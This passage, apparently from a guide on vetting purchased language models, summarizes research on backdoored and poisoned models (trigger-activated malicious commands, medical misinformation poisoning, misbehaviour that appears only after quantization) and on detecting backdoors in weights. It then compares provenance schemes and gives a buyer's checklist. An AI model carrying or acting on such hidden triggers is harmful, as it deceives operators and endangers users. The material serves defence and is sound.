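A backdoor can also pass if the seller removes the poisoned examples before handing over the data, because the buyer's trial cases are unlikely to contain the trigger. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested models that produce a malicious command when their input contains a trigger. After the later stages of training, these models never produced the command on one set of ordinary requests, and they did their normal work as well as clean models.

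Bad medical training data can be equally hard to notice. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes an experiment in which Alber and colleagues replaced 0.001 percent of a model's training data with medical misinformation. Harmful answers to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8 percent, while scores on standard language tests stayed the same.

A rebuild also won't reveal that a dishonest seller has prepared the full-precision weights to misbehave only after quantization. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) describes such weights for three models and nine formats of the kind the buyer is using. In a test of insecure code, the attack made a difference of 88.7 percentage points. The attack may be hard to carry out, since Liu and Tsai could not get it to work in a preliminary attempt on a small model. The buyer should still run safety tests on the 4-bit file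 itself.

Researchers are looking for backdoors directly in the weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) compares the changes in a suspect fine-tune with those in clean ones. Its method detected every backdoored model tested, but in one trial it also flagged two of six clean models, which had been trained at a lower learning rate. An adjustment removed these false alarms. The method looks promising, but the results are for small models, and the buyer would need several clean fine-tunes for comparison.

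### The schemes compared

The table shows what each scheme contributes against each kind of deception, assuming that the buyer actually checks it.

| Deception | Signing | Build records | Bills of materials | Model cards | Tests on the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered copy | Exposes it | Expose a changed file by its hash | Expose a changed file if they list its hash | No help unless signed | A rebuild exposes changed weights, but not a changed template |
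| Invented or impersonated issuer | Exposes an impostor if the buyer knows the right account | Expose an impostor if the buyer knows the right build process | No help | No help | No help |
| Lying issuer | No help | Help only if somebody else controls the recording | No help | Give scores that a buyer can retest | Can expose a false base model, but rarely hidden training data |
| Honest issuer repeating a lie | No help | Give hashes to check with the source | Name the source to ask | May name the source | Can expose the wrong base model, but not a false licence |
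| Hijacked issuing process | A log can expose a stolen key | Help if the build service isolates its builds | No help | No help | A rebuild exposes tampering during quantization, but not during training |
| Genuine paper, wrong object | Exposes it | Expose it | Expose it if they list the hash | Expose it only if they list the hash | Can show that the file does not fit the description |

The seller wrote all five papers in this example, so a buyer reading the row for a lying issuer should not count their agreement as five pieces of evidence. Suppose one seller in 20 hides some of its training data. A liar can make the papers agree as easily as an honest seller can, so after reading them the buyer should still put the chance of hidden data at about one in 20. AOG's shipment memos agreed with its forged certificates for the same reason. The buyer should count the people or machines that observed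 a fact independently. The seller is the only source for the training data, while the base model has two others: the laboratory, which vouches for its checkpoint, and the lineage test, which connects that checkpoint to the file.

The build record adds independent evidence only if a service outside the seller's control hashed the data during training, so the buyer has to ask who ran the service.

The entry for bills of materials against a repeated lie is also easy to overrate, because a bill that names the data company only shows the buyer where to start asking questions.

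### A shorter procedure

A small buyer cannot spend 100 hours on training data or two days on a rebuild. This version should take about half a day, not counting time spent waiting for replies:

1. Get the seller's signing account from the contract or from a known contact, then check the signature and every hash. Stop if either check fails.
2. Read the chat template, look for anything after the weights, and refuse a model that needs to run unexplained code.
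3. Ask for a signed statement of the base model's hash, the sources of the training data, and the hash of the file that earned the advertised score. If the seller refuses, buy elsewhere.
4. Compare the base model's hash with the laboratory's signed release, and run a quick lineage test.
5. Try 20 to 50 of the buyer's own cases on the delivered file, including some where a wrong answer would do harm.
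6. Look for somebody who has already done the costly checks. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) describes signed summaries, in which a trusted verifier examines several records and publishes one result. Find out who the verifier is and who paid for the work.
7. Keep a copy of the checked files and install only from that copy. Run the model without internet access at first, and have a person approve what it writes.

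The last step, having a doctor read each letter, is the most effective against fakes that pass every check, because the doctor may notice a wrong dose whatever caused it. It does not address private letters in the training data. A buyer who needs assurance about those should choose a model whose training was recorded by an independent service.
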